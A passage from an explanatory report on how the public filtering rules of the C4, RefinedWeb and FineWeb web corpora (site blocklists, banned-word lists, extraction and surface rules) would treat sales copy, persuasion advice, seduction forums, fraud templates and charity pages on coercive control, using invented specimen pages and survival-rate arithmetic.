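# How the quality filters behind C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb treat sales copy, persuasion advice and manipulation manuals

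## What the filters are and what counts as manipulation text

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) over an enormous body of text. Much of that text comes from the web, and many developers start from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied public web pages since 2007 and lets anyone download them. The raw archive makes poor training material, so developers first run it through a series of automatic filters that discard most of it, then train the model only on what remains.

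The web also holds a great deal of writing about getting people to do things: sales letters, advice on being persuasive, seduction forums, scripts for fraud, and pages that explain such tactics so that readers can recognise them. There is little direct evidence of what the filters do to this writing, and no published study seems to have counted it before and after filtering. But the filtering rules for three widely used English corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, are public, and a good deal follows from them alone.

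### From a crawl to a corpus

Common Crawl releases a new snapshot every month or two. The April 2024 snapshot holds 2.7 billion pages and 386 tebibytes of HTML, according to the blog post on *FineWeb*, a corpus made by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Each snapshot comes as both raw HTML and ready-made plain text. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, built C4 from the plain text and found that it was largely gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicates rather than natural language.

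Hugging Face later tried both routes on a single snapshot. The ready-made text gave a larger dataset, 254 billion tokens against 200 billion, but its quality was much worse, and many of the extra tokens were page boilerplate. RefinedWeb and FineWeb start from the HTML instead and use trafilatura, a program that tries to extract only the main text of a page. This matters because later filters count lines and repetitions, and a forum thread has very different lines when its buttons and signatures are still attached.

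Each corpus then applies its own combination of a few common tools. Blocklists remove pages by web domain or by the words on them. Surface rules test countable features such as length, repetition, punctuation and symbols. Deduplication removes repeated or nearly identical pages or passages. Some pipelines also assess quality with a perplexity filter or a quality classifier. A perplexity filter measures how badly a small language model predicts a page. A low score means the page resembles the text the model was trained on, usually Wikipedia. A quality classifier is a small trained model that scores each page, and the pipeline keeps only the highest-scoring pages. If either kind of filter learns from a sample of supposedly good writing, that sample is its reference text.

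*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) and *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describe their pipelines step by step. Raffel and colleagues list C4's rules without specifying an order, so the table follows the order in the C4 build script that Hugging Face hosts.

| Corpus | Starting material | Steps, in order | Tokens at the end | Perplexity filter or quality classifier |
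|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (2019) | One snapshot (April 2019), ready-made text | One copy per web address; surface rules and banned-word list; repeated three-sentence spans; English test (0.99) | 156 billion | Neither |
| RefinedWeb (2023) | Common Crawl snapshots, raw HTML | Site blocklist and address score; text extraction; English test (0.65); repetition and quality rules; removal of stray lines; near-duplicate pages; repeated passages; revisited addresses | 5 trillion (600 billion public) | Neither |
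| FineWeb (2024) | 96 snapshots, raw HTML | Site blocklist; text extraction; English test (0.65); repetition and quality rules; near-duplicate pages within each snapshot; C4's surface rules except the one on end punctuation; three new surface rules; masking of email and IP addresses | 15 trillion | Neither |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | FineWeb | All of FineWeb's steps, then a score for educational value from 0 to 5, with a cut-off at 3 | 1.3 trillion | Quality classifier |

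The sizes are accurate only to about an order of magnitude. The C4 figure comes from *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, an audit of the corpus by Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021). The FineWeb paper, by Penedo and colleagues, puts C4 at 172 billion tokens, while the RefinedWeb paper puts it at about 360 billion, partly because teams split text into tokens differently. The corpora also change in size. FineWeb had grown to 18.5 trillion tokens by July 2025, when Hugging Face added the snapshots from the first half of that year, according to its dataset card.

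The amount of text each chain of filters removes is clearer. RefinedWeb kept 48% of the original documents after filtering by web address, extracting the text and filtering by language, 23% after the surface rules, and a little over 10% after deduplication. FineWeb had 36 trillion tokens after the first round of rules, 20 trillion after deduplication and 15 trillion after the remaining rules.

The FineWeb paper puts deduplication before the C4 rules and the new rules, while the *FineWeb Datasheet* and the dataset card both list it after them. The order makes no difference for a page that exists once, but it could matter for a text that circulates in hundreds of slightly different copies, because FineWeb's deduplication keeps one copy at random. If deduplication comes first, the copy it keeps may then fail a surface rule, and the text is lost. If the rules come first, deduplication chooses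 only among copies that have already passed. The paper's order is the safer reading because the token counts above follow it.

### What the three corpora do not use

C4, RefinedWeb and plain FineWeb don't use a trained model to judge quality, whether a perplexity filter or a learned quality classifier. They use a trained model to score text only when testing whether a page is in English.

RefinedWeb and FineWeb were deliberately built without machine-learned quality filters. Penedo and colleagues wrote that they used machine-learned filtering in RefinedWeb only for language identification, to avoid introducing further biases. Hugging Face's reason on the FineWeb card is more specific. According to the card, filters that judge quality by similarity to a source such as Wikipedia are known to remove certain dialects disproportionately.

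Perplexity filtering comes from other corpora. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) scored web pages with a model trained on Wikipedia and sorted them into three equal parts: a head, a middle and a tail. It deleted nothing based on the score, since some of the tail might be useful for particular purposes. According to the survey of earlier datasets in the FineWeb paper, CC-100 kept only text with low perplexity, and RedPajama added to the CCNet pipeline a classifier that separates Wikipedia-level pages from random ones. The builders of GPT-3's training set also used a classifier, trained on Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. The assumption about "quality filters" is therefore correct for many corpora, but not for C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb.

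FineWeb-Edu adds a learned classifier, which keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, under a tenth. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss, 90%, for both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, another corpus with a model-based filter. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs-Edu* applies a recipe inspired by FineWeb-Edu to PDF documents in 69 languages.

In three of the four corpora, only lists, tests of form and a search for duplicates could keep a manipulation manual out of the training data. No published step checks whether a page deceives or pressures readers. The closest is RefinedWeb's URL filter, which targets fraudulent sites as well as adult ones but checks only a page's address, not its content.

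### What counts as a manipulation playbook

A manipulation playbook is text that teaches people to influence others by deception, pressure or exploiting their weaknesses, or that someone can reuse as a template for doing so. The definition leaves out ordinary persuasion. An article about asking for a pay rise counts as a playbook if it advises readers to lie about a rival offer, but not if it only advises them to state their case clearly and pick a calm moment.

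Text can manipulate its readers, teach manipulation, or describe manipulation in order to protect people. A sales letter with a false deadline manipulates the reader without explaining anything. Members of a seduction forum teach manipulation when they trade techniques. Protective descriptions include a charity's page on coercive control, the pattern of domination by which one partner isolates, monitors and frightens the other.

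These categories overlap. A fraud message manipulates its recipient, but other fraudsters can also use it as a template, so it counts as a playbook even though it contains no instructions. Sales letters raise a milder version of the same problem, since copywriters can learn by imitating them. Text that teaches manipulation is harder to separate from text that protects people against it. A list of "dark psychology" tricks (a popular label for techniques of covert influence) and a charity's list of warning signs may describe the same behaviour in nearly the same words, and dark psychology writers often say they are helping readers defend themselves. A person can usually tell the two apart by what the page encourages the reader to do next, but a rule that counts line endings cannot detect this.

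Any count of manipulation text depends heavily on how the counter defines it. Someone who includes all pushy advertising will find far more than someone who counts only explicit instruction in deceit, and the two could reach opposite conclusions about the same filter.

### Six specimen pages

The six pages below are invented to illustrate the published rules, with features meant to be plausible for their kind. Nobody has run them through the actual software, so any verdict on them is deduced from the rules. As in the filters, a "line" is the text between two line breaks, so a whole paragraph counts as one line.

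| Specimen | Words | Lines | Lines with end punctuation | Lines under 30 characters | Characters in repeated lines | Wording | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales letter | 4,500 | 300 | 85% | 15% | 3% | Headings in capitals, many exclamation marks, no slang | A site for one product |
| Self-help article on influence | 1,800 | 45 | 85% | 10% | 0% | Edited prose, normal capitals, no slang | A large self-improvement magazine |
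| Forum thread on seduction tactics | 900 | 80 | 45% | 35% | 12% | Mostly lower case, in-group jargon, several obscene words | A small forum on that subject |
| "Dark psychology" list article | 1,200 | 60 | 65% | 30% | 1% | Numbered headings, plain prose, no slang | An advertising-funded site full of lists |
| Fraud message template | 250 | 12 | 90% | 10% | 0% | Formal tone, a few stray capitals, blanks in square brackets | Several hundred unrelated sites |
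| Charity page on coercive control | 1,000 | 50 | 60% | 20% | 0% | Plain prose and bullet points, direct terms for sexual violence | A registered charity's own site |

The sales letter has repeated lines because its invitation to order appears about once per screen. The forum thread has them because members quote one another. The fraud template repeats nothing within the page, but nearly identical copies appear on other sites, some of which post it to warn people. The charity's page is carefully edited, but it has a lower share of punctuated lines than the sales letter because most of its bullet points lack a full stop.

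The figures are round, and different ones could change whether a specimen passes a filter. For example, a thread whose members never quoted one another would have almost no repeated lines, and real seduction forums presumably contain threads with and without quoting. The specimens can show which features trigger a rule, but finding out how common those features are on the web requires counts of real pages.

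### Survival rate and enrichment factor

A filter's survival rate for a kind of page is the share of those pages that it keeps. The enrichment factor is that kind's share of the corpus after filtering divided by its share before, so a value above 1 means the filter increased that kind's share.

Suppose a crawl has 1,000,000 pages, of which 2,000, or 0.2%, are manipulation playbooks. A filter keeps 100,000 pages, including 300 playbooks. The playbooks' survival rate is 300 out of 2,000, or 15%. Their share of the filtered corpus is 300 out of 100,000, or 0.3%, so their enrichment factor is 0.3 divided by 0.2, or 1.5. Although the filter removed 85% of the playbooks, their share rose because it removed 90% of all pages.

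If a filter keeps a fraction *s* of the playbooks and a fraction *S* of all pages, the enrichment factor is *s*/*S*. RefinedWeb's chain keeps only a little over a tenth of its input, so a kind of page can lose four fifths of its members and still nearly double its share of the dataset.

Survival rates need to specify pages or tokens, because the two can differ widely. Dodge and colleagues count 1.1 billion pages and 1.4 trillion tokens in the English part of C4's snapshot before cleaning, and 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens afterwards, so about a third of the pages survived but only a ninth of the tokens. C4's rules delete single lines as well as whole pages, so a page can survive with much of its text gone. A sales letter that lost its headings and half its bullet points would still count as one surviving page.

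Published comparisons often give neither number. The *FineWeb Datasheet* includes a chart of topics in samples from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, but the chart gives only the difference in each topic's share. A cluster labelled "Dating, Relationships, Places" is 0.5 percentage points smaller in FineWeb-Edu. A fall from 1% to 0.5% would mean an enrichment factor of 0.5, a heavy loss, while a fall from 5% to 4.5% would mean a factor of 0.9, a slight one.

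### The hypothesis

The hypothesis to test is that the filters keep polished persuasion text and remove crude forum text. If so, the self-help article should pass nearly every filter, the seduction thread should pass almost none, and the other four specimens should fall in between. Across the corpus, polished playbooks should have an enrichment factor above 1 and crude ones a factor below 1. If the hypothesis is right, filtering changes the style of the manipulation text in a model's training data more than the amount, and the model learns manipulation mostly from well-written text.

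Either half could be wrong on its own. Polished text could pass every surface rule and still be removed because an educational classifier scores it low or because a hundred sites carry the same article. Crude text could get through because a corpus has no rule against crudeness. C4 has a list of banned words, while RefinedWeb filters adult content only by web address.

Wenzek and colleagues give some reason to expect the pattern. Their perplexity score put journalism and other well-written text in the head, the best-scoring group. It put blog comments in a spoken style and specialised forums with their own jargon in the tail, although these were valid text. This finding is very close to the hypothesis, but none of the three main corpora uses a perplexity filter.

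The FineWeb paper gives a more direct hint. Penedo and colleagues trained one set of models on FineWeb and another on FineWeb-Edu, then measured their perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A higher perplexity on a source suggests that the model saw less text like it in training. On a forum of pick-up artists, men who trade techniques for seducing women, perplexity was 25.1 for FineWeb and 33.3 for FineWeb-Edu, a rise of about a third. On a general sample of Common Crawl, it rose from 14.5 to 18.3, or about a quarter. The educational classifier does seem to make models worse at predicting text from seduction forums, but most of that effect also appears on ordinary web text.

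## Lists of banned sites and banned words

RefinedWeb and FineWeb both begin by checking each page's address against a list of unwanted sites, because looking up an address takes far less computation than processing the page. This check can remove a seduction forum before any of its text is extracted. C4 uses a list of banned words instead of a list of sites, and removes any page that contains one of them.

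### RefinedWeb's list of sites

RefinedWeb's adult filter checks only page addresses, using a blocklist of about 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. Penedo and colleagues chose this design partly because machine-learned filters tend to remove too much text from minorities, and partly because word lists like C4's also remove legal and medical pages.

The blocklist, usually called UT1, comes from Université Toulouse Capitole in France and is a collection of lists, one per theme. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji et al., 2022) reports that schools typically use it to control internet access, that both people and robots contribute sites, and that one maintainer updates it two or three times a week. RefinedWeb's builders picked the ten categories they thought likely to contain adult or malicious content, spam or unstructured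 text.

| UT1 category | What it covers | Entries in RefinedWeb's copy |
|---|---|---|
| adult | Sites from eroticism to hard pornography | 4,516,478 |
| phishing | Sites that imitate others to steal passwords, and malware | 42,445 |
| dating | Dating sites | 3,829 |
| gambling | Online casinos | 1,365 |
| filehosting | Sites that host files, videos, pictures or music | 909 |
| ddos | Sites related to attacks that overload a server | 421 |
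| agressif | Hate, racism and the like | 390 |
| chat | Online chat sites | 244 |
| mixed adult | Sites with some adult content | 153 |
| arjel | Gambling sites regulated in France | 69 |

These categories add up to 4,566,303 entries, and 98.9% of them are adult sites. Phishing, at just under 1%, is the only category defined by deception, and it covers sites that deceive their visitors rather than sites that teach deception. The "agressif" category is about hate, though its name might suggest bullying or coercion.

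The address score uses three lists of words, which Penedo and colleagues compiled by inspecting pages with some help from ToxicBERT, a model that rates how toxic a text is. A single word from the strict list bans a page, even inside a longer string or broken up by dots and hyphens, which shady sites use to escape filters. A single word from the hard list, such as "porn", also bans a page, but only as a whole word. The soft list holds words like "sex", "webcam" and "escort", and the filter removes a page only if it finds at least two of them, which protects most medical and legal pages. Every example that Penedo and colleagues give relates to sex, and a site called "influence-secrets" or "make-anyone-say-yes" would score nothing.

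The RefinedWeb team also checked the blocklist for mistakes by running it over 832 million pages. It matched 6.04 million of them, or 0.73%. Some entries matched a single page and others as many as 79,000, so the team manually reviewed every entry with more than 4,000 matches and removed the harmless ones from the list. Fewer than 100 domains were wrongly listed, but they accounted for a significant share of the pages the list removed, because they were pop culture news sites and blogging platforms with thousands of pages each. Unblocking a blogging platform unblocks every blog on it, including any that give seduction tips.

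The blocklist removes only 0.73% of all pages, so it also has little effect on the makeup of the rest of the corpus. A kind of page that it never removes gains an enrichment factor of 1/0.9927, or about 1.007. The list could only matter for manipulation text if it contained the sites that publish it.

### The categories that RefinedWeb left out

Université Toulouse Capitole's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017) had more than sixty categories by October 2024, and several that RefinedWeb did not use seem to relate to manipulation.

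| Category not chosen | Entries, October 2024 | Description in the list | Possible connection with manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| publicite | 4,644 | Advertisement | Sales copy |
| fakenews | 1,085 | Sites that provide fake news | Deception of readers |
| forums | 225 | Forum sites | Members trading techniques |
| sect | 145 | Sect | Recruitment and control of members |
| marketingware | 47 | "Very special marketing sites" | Pressure selling, perhaps |
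| astrology | 29 | Astrology | Sales to credulous readers |

Adding the "publicite", "forums", "sect" and "marketingware" lists would probably have changed little. The maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, described "publicite" in 2020 as a list of banner and ad sites, meaning the places that advertisements come from. That description doesn't fit a sales letter on its own product site. In the same notes he described "forums" as common public mail and chat, and its 225 entries can cover only a small fraction of the forums on the web. "Sect" (the French *secte* usually means a cult) is the most relevant because it concerns groups that may recruit through pressure, but what such a group publishes about itself need not include instructions for recruiting. The description of "marketingware" is too vague to tell whether adding it would have mattered.

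No UT1 category covers copywriting, influence or seduction. A list of UT1 category names from OpenWrt, a router software project, includes a newer category for AI but none for persuasion.

Seduction sites might still fall under "dating", which RefinedWeb does use. This is unlikely, because the category's description, "Dating, matching site for single person", fits a matchmaking service and not a forum where men swap opening lines. But contributors add sites one at a time, and some may well have filed a seduction forum under "dating" or "adult". The domain files are free to download, so anyone could check them for a few dozen such forums in an afternoon. Until somebody does, it is safest to assume that the list removes a few of these sites by accident and misses most of them.

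The list also changes over time. Between RefinedWeb's copy and the October 2024 version, phishing entries rose from 42,445 to 135,598 and gambling entries from 1,365 to 5,661. Builders filter a corpus with whichever copy they downloaded, so a fraudulent site added to the list a month later stays in the corpus.

### Why RefinedWeb has no Reddit

Besides adult sites, RefinedWeb's address filter blocks sixteen domains that developers commonly use as separate, curated sources of training text. Reddit is one of them, so the filter excludes it regardless of how its members write. The others include Wikipedia, arXiv, GitHub, Stack Overflow, Hacker News and CourtListener, which publishes court records.

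Penedo and colleagues wanted to show that web pages alone could train a good model, and the result would have been less convincing if most of those pages had come from Wikipedia. They also expected other developers to combine RefinedWeb with curated sources, and leaving those sources out meant those developers wouldn't have to deduplicate again.

RefinedWeb's exclusion of whole sites removes seduction threads on Reddit, along with Wikipedia's articles on coercive control and the court opinions on CourtListener that describe how a fraud worked. This exclusion would explain much of any shortage of forum text in RefinedWeb, so a low count would be weak evidence that the filters remove crude writing. The Reddit threads may still end up in a model's training data if a developer adds a separate Reddit collection.

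### What FineWeb took over

FineWeb starts with part of RefinedWeb's setup, including a URL blocklist. In the FineWeb paper, Penedo and colleagues describe the blocklist's purpose only as removing adult content. RefinedWeb's stated aim also included catching fraudulent sites, so FineWeb's list may not stop phishing pages. The steps listed in the FineWeb paper do not include dropping Reddit or the other curated sources.

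FineWeb also borrowed rules from C4, because models trained on C4 still did better on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. It tested the rules that target lines without end punctuation, lines that mention JavaScript or cookie policies, short pages, placeholder text and curly brackets, but not the list of banned words. So neither RefinedWeb nor FineWeb has a word rule to remove a page full of obscenities if its site is not on a blocklist.

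### C4's banned words

C4's word list came from Shutterstock, a stock photo company. According to Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company uses the list to filter the results of its autocomplete and recommendation systems, and it decides what to include by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" This question is sensible for a search box, because users can still type a word that the box doesn't suggest. But C4's builders used the same list to delete whole pages, so a single listed word removes all the other text on its page from the corpus.

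Dodge and colleagues measured how much text the word list removed by comparing C4 with an otherwise identical version made without it. That version has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, while C4 has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The list removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. By these counts, the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430.

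This difference would be expected from a rule that removes a page for a single match. Suppose that listed words turn up at random, on average once in every 10,000 words of ordinary prose. A page of *n* words then passes with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, which is about 98% for a message of 250 words, 91% for a page of 900 words and 64% for a sales letter of 4,500 words. If a 900-word forum thread uses a listed word on average once in every 200 words, its chance of passing is about 1%. These rates are invented, and real words cluster by topic instead of falling at random, but the calculation shows that the rule is more likely to remove a page if it is long, as well as if its language is crude.

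Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the list had removed and grouped them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the others contained hate speech, but others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* found that C4's banned-word list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual. The list also removed 42% of pages whose dialect most resembled African American English and 32% of those closest to Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English.

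The dialect figures come closest to evidence about forum talk. The topic model behind them was trained on 60 million tweets, so its results may reflect how informal a text is as well as who probably wrote it. If so, filtering removed far more pages of informal writing in general than of edited prose. However, the work did not include a count of seduction threads, and the removal rate for one dialect can't simply be applied to a slangy forum.

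The list of banned words also affected the token vocabulary of the first model trained on C4. That vocabulary came from the cleaned English text and some French, German and Romanian. No page of the cleaned English contained the word "sex", so the vocabulary has no token for it and the model has to assemble the word from "s" and "ex".

### Why polite coercion gets through

The list bans particular words, but manipulation doesn't require any of them. "If you loved me, you'd give me your password" contains no listed word. Neither does advice to gradually cut a partner off from her friends, invent a rival buyer, or tell an elderly customer that the bank will freeze her account by noon. Dodge and colleagues make the same point about hateful and lewd text, which people can express through innuendo and small slights without using a listed word. They recommend against using blocklists of words to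 filter web text at all.

Seduction forums are more likely than other manipulation playbooks to contain listed words, because they are about sex and their members write informally. A word filter can remove a thread for being frank about bodies, regardless of its advice on wearing down a refusal. The same advice would pass if a magazine editor rewrote it as "how to handle hesitation".

C4's word list keeps 365 of every 395 pages that reach it, so a page type that never contains a listed word has an enrichment factor of 395/365, or 1.08, from this step. Counted in tokens, the factor is 198/156, or 1.27. This fairly large boost applies to all clean-worded text, including gardening advice, tax guidance and manipulation. The list reduces the share of any page type that loses more than 7.6% of its pages. Crude seduction threads almost certainly lose more than that, although no one has measured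 how much more.

The word list supports the hypothesis that filters keep polished persuasion and drop crude talk, but only in C4. Even there, the list is a poor way to filter out crude talk, because the same word can get both a crude thread and a leaflet on sexual health removed.

### What harm filters in other models look for

Perhaps other developers have built a filter that targets manipulation directly. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and the filters they describe for removing harmful content from training data. They sorted what they found into eight types:

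- using only authoritative sources, such as Wikipedia and books;
- selecting web pages through a signal such as votes on Reddit;
- comparing pages with supposedly high-quality text;
- classifiers for toxic language;
- rules and word lists;
- blocklists of sites;
- human judgement while building the dataset;
- a developer's own safety policy.

The classifiers detect toxicity and hate speech, and the word lists cover obscenity or slurs. RefinedWeb is the review's only example for site blocklists. As the review describes them, none of these filters targets persuasion or deception.

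No developer in Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey has publicly described a manipulation filter for training data, which is decent but not conclusive evidence that none exists. Stranisci and Hardmeier define harmful content as anything that might hurt groups vulnerable to discrimination, and they searched the developers' reports for words such as "toxic", "bias", "hate" and "stereotype", so they could have missed a filter against scams. The safety policies are even harder to judge. In its Gemini report, for instance, Google says only that it removed harmful content according to its policies, which could cover fraud. The reports for ten more entries in the survey, including GPT-4 and Claude, mention no filtering strategy for harm.

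Stranisci and Hardmeier also tried seven filters on web text. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from the August 2024 snapshot and looked at sentences that named a known person. The Shutterstock list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the mentions, depending on the person's gender and origin. The five words that triggered it most often included "sex", "porn" and "nude". A list of hate terms and three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1%. These tools differed in what they flagged as harmful. One classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another flagged.

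Two of the filters in the experiment judged quality rather than harm, by comparing text with a sample of good writing. The filter that used Wikipedia as its sample kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged. The one that used pages popular on Reddit kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both quality filters therefore raised the share of flagged sentences, by a factor of at least 1.06 with Wikipedia and 1.26 with the Reddit pages. The experiment covered only sentences about named people, and the harm filters looked for toxic language, which is not the same as manipulation.

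### The six specimens

The table below checks each specimen against both kinds of list. The sites column follows RefinedWeb's rules because they are described in the most detail.

| Specimen | Site list and address words | C4's banned words |
|---|---|---|
| Sales letter | Passes | Passes, but its length is a risk |
| Self-help article on influence | Passes | Passes |
| Forum thread on seduction tactics | Passes, unless the forum is on the list or has sexual words in its address | Fails |
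| "Dark psychology" list article | Passes | Passes, unless it mentions sex |
| Fraud message template | Fails on known phishing sites, passes elsewhere | Passes |
| Charity page on coercive control | Passes | Almost certainly fails |

The site list removes little sales copy, persuasion advice or manipulation material. Even fraud templates, which should be the easiest to block, stay in the corpus after phishing sites are blocked, because many other sites carry copies. One copy is enough to expose a model to the wording, though fewer copies mean less exposure.

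Whether the filter removes the seduction thread depends on the name of the forum hosting it. A name like "porn-talk" is enough for the hard list to remove the thread. If the name contains "sex" and no other suspicious word, the soft list lets it through. Most likely the forum's name refers to confidence or attraction, which wouldn't trigger the filter.

C4's list gives the result that the hypothesis predicts for the thread and the self-help article, but it also removes the charity's page, which the hypothesis does not mention. The page uses direct terms for sexual violence because a reader trying to decide whether her partner's behaviour is abuse needs them. "Sex" is on the list, so one sentence about a partner who demands it is enough to remove the page. The list does not remove the "dark psychology" article, which may describe the same partner from his side, as someone who "controls the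 frame" and "rewards compliance".

Two invented pages can't establish how often this happens. But the clusters on medicine and law that Dodge and colleagues found suggest that the list routinely removes frank, serious writing about the body, which includes advice for victims of sexual coercion. If the pattern holds across real pages, C4 lost some of its best descriptions of manipulation and some of its crudest instructions, but kept the politely worded instructions. RefinedWeb and FineWeb avoid this loss, but they also pass the seduction thread to the next filters, where its short lines and repeated quotations matter more than its language.

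## Rules about length, repetition, punctuation and layout

Most of the remaining rules in C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb are surface rules, which remove a page or some of its lines if a count crosses a limit. These rules run on plain text extracted from the page, and the extraction already loses more of a forum thread or a shop page than of an article.

### What extraction does to shops and forums

C4's ready-made text includes menus and buttons along with the rest of the page, so a forum thread arrives with its replies. RefinedWeb and FineWeb extract text with trafilatura, which may drop the replies. According to its documentation, trafilatura balances precision (leaving out clutter) against recall (keeping all the valid text). For FineWeb, Hugging Face used a setting that favours precision, which drops more of the doubtful text. RefinedWeb's builders also deleted every web address from the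 extracted text, though this step leaves in the sentences on a sales page that urge people to click the links.

How much text goes missing depends on the type of page. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) tested 13 extraction programs on pages collected between September 2025 and March 2026. It scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when a program extracts exactly the right words. Trafilatura scored 0.924 on articles, 0.751 on pages that market a service, 0.575 on forums and 0.562 on product pages.

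Extraction programs identify clutter partly by the labels in a page's code. Some discard anything labelled as a comment, even on forums, where the comments are the content. Shops often keep product details in a block of structured data that most of these programs don't read. Marketing pages spread their text over five to fifteen sections, so a program that looks for one main block finds only part of it.

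Trafilatura's average F1 of 0.575 on forums is about what a program would score if it extracted 40% of the words in every thread, such as the opening post and a few replies, and nothing else. Its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.4, so its F1 would be 2 × 1 × 0.4 / (1 + 0.4), or 0.57. Trafilatura's actual average presumably mixes threads that it extracts whole with threads that it mostly loses.

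*AICC* (2025) gives trafilatura the same score, 0.575, on a different set of forum and question-and-answer pages, using a slightly different measure. A parser based on a language model scored 0.767 on those pages. Developers of rival extraction programs made both comparisons and had a reason to look for trafilatura's weak spots, but they found the same weakness on different pages, and Foley's explanation for it is plausible.

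This gives the hypothesis some support, but crudeness isn't the cause, since a polite forum about roses loses as many replies as a seduction forum. Poor extraction can even help a thread survive. If trafilatura keeps a 250-word opening post that explains a technique but drops the replies, it removes the short answers and repeated quotations that could have led a later filter to reject the page.

### The test for English

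C4 keeps a page only if the program langdetect gives it at least a 99% probability of being in English. RefinedWeb and FineWeb use another program, fastText, and require a score of only 0.65. The two programs calculate their scores differently, so the thresholds aren't directly comparable, but C4's is much stricter.

RefinedWeb's fastText classifier, trained on Wikipedia, identifies 176 languages from short runs of characters. According to Penedo and colleagues, pages that score below 0.65 for every language usually contain no natural text. A seduction thread full of abbreviations and invented terms is still recognisably English, so it should pass RefinedWeb's threshold. It could plausibly miss C4's 99% threshold for English, which a magazine article on influence would meet. The size of this effect is unknown.

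### C4's rules for lines

C4 edits pages line by line, which partly makes up for the menus and buttons in its ready-made text. The rules are short:

- keep a line only if it ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark;
- keep a line only if it has at least three words;
- delete lines that mention JavaScript, and lines with standard wording about cookies or terms of use;
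- remove the whole page if it has fewer than five sentences, contains the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or contains a curly bracket, which usually means computer code.

Exclamation marks count as valid line endings, which favors sales copy. The filter keeps "ONLY THREE LEFT AT THIS PRICE!" but would remove the same line without the exclamation mark. It also removes a charity's bullet point, "checks your phone without asking", unless it ends with a full stop.

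The rule about line endings rarely removes a whole page, because a page needs only five punctuated sentences to pass. Dolma, another large open corpus, has a stricter version that removes a page if more than half of its lines lack end punctuation. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-generated text, follows a relaxed version of Dolma's filter. But it uses this rule only to clean pages, because the full rule removed many valid texts surrounded by a lot of unpunctuated boilerplate.

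### The Gopher rules

RefinedWeb and FineWeb take most of their page rules from Gopher, a DeepMind language model described in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021). Gopher's developers chose simple rules over a trained classifier because they worried about bias, as the builders of RefinedWeb and FineWeb later did. They also considered ranking pages by the probability a language model assigned to the text, but repetitive text scores well on that measure even when its quality is poor.

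| What the rule counts | The page fails if |
|---|---|
| Words | There are fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 |
| Average word length | It is under 3 or over 10 characters |
| Hash signs or ellipses, per word | There is more than 1 for every 10 words |
| Lines that start with a bullet point | They exceed 90% of lines |
| Lines that end in an ellipsis | They exceed 30% of lines |
| Words with at least one letter | They make up less than 80% of words |
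| Common words (the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with) | Fewer than two of the eight appear |
| Repeated lines, and repeated paragraphs | Either exceeds 30% by number or 20% by characters |
| The most frequent phrase of 2, 3 or 4 words | It fills more than 20%, 18% or 16% of characters |
| All repeated phrases of 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 words | They fill more than 15%, 14%, 13%, 12%, 11% or 10% of characters |

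Almost any persuasive text written by a person will contain two of the eight common words and use words of normal length. Those rules mainly catch pages of search keywords, code and gibberish. Copywriters like to end a line with three dots to draw the reader on to the next, but few sales pages probably do this on 30% of their lines.

Length matters more for fraud. A text message that tells the recipient to pay a small delivery fee may have only 25 words, and a page containing only that message fails. The same message passes when it appears in a 600-word article about delivery scams or in a collection of scripts for fraudsters.

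The repetition rule removes far more pages than the rules about symbols. *AboutMe* (2024) applied Dolma's version of the Gopher rules to pages from websites whose owners describe themselves, and found that the repetition rule affected 13.4% of pages, the ellipsis rule 1.1%, the symbol rule 0.14% and the bullet rule 0.04%. The length rule was the other one that many pages failed.

Developers still use these limits. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline with the same Gopher thresholds, plus caps on things like digits, brackets and web addresses. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb's approach to other languages, still requires two common words per page and changes only the word list to suit each language.

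### RefinedWeb's line corrections

Menus, calls to action and social media counters still got through RefinedWeb's text extraction, so its builders added rules for single lines. The filter discards a line if it is mostly capital letters, contains only numbers, is a counter such as "3 likes" or has only one word. If a line of ten words or fewer contains a typical button phrase, the filter removes just that phrase. Penedo and colleagues give as examples "sign-in" at the start of a line, "Read more..." at the end and "items in cart" anywhere.

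If the flagged lines contain more than 5% of a page's words, the filter removes the whole page. Of all the surface rules, this one is the most likely to remove old-fashioned sales letters, because they put their headings in capitals.

Penedo and colleagues don't list these line corrections among FineWeb's steps. A page with many headings in capitals can therefore fail in RefinedWeb but pass the corresponding stage in FineWeb.

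### How FineWeb chose its rules

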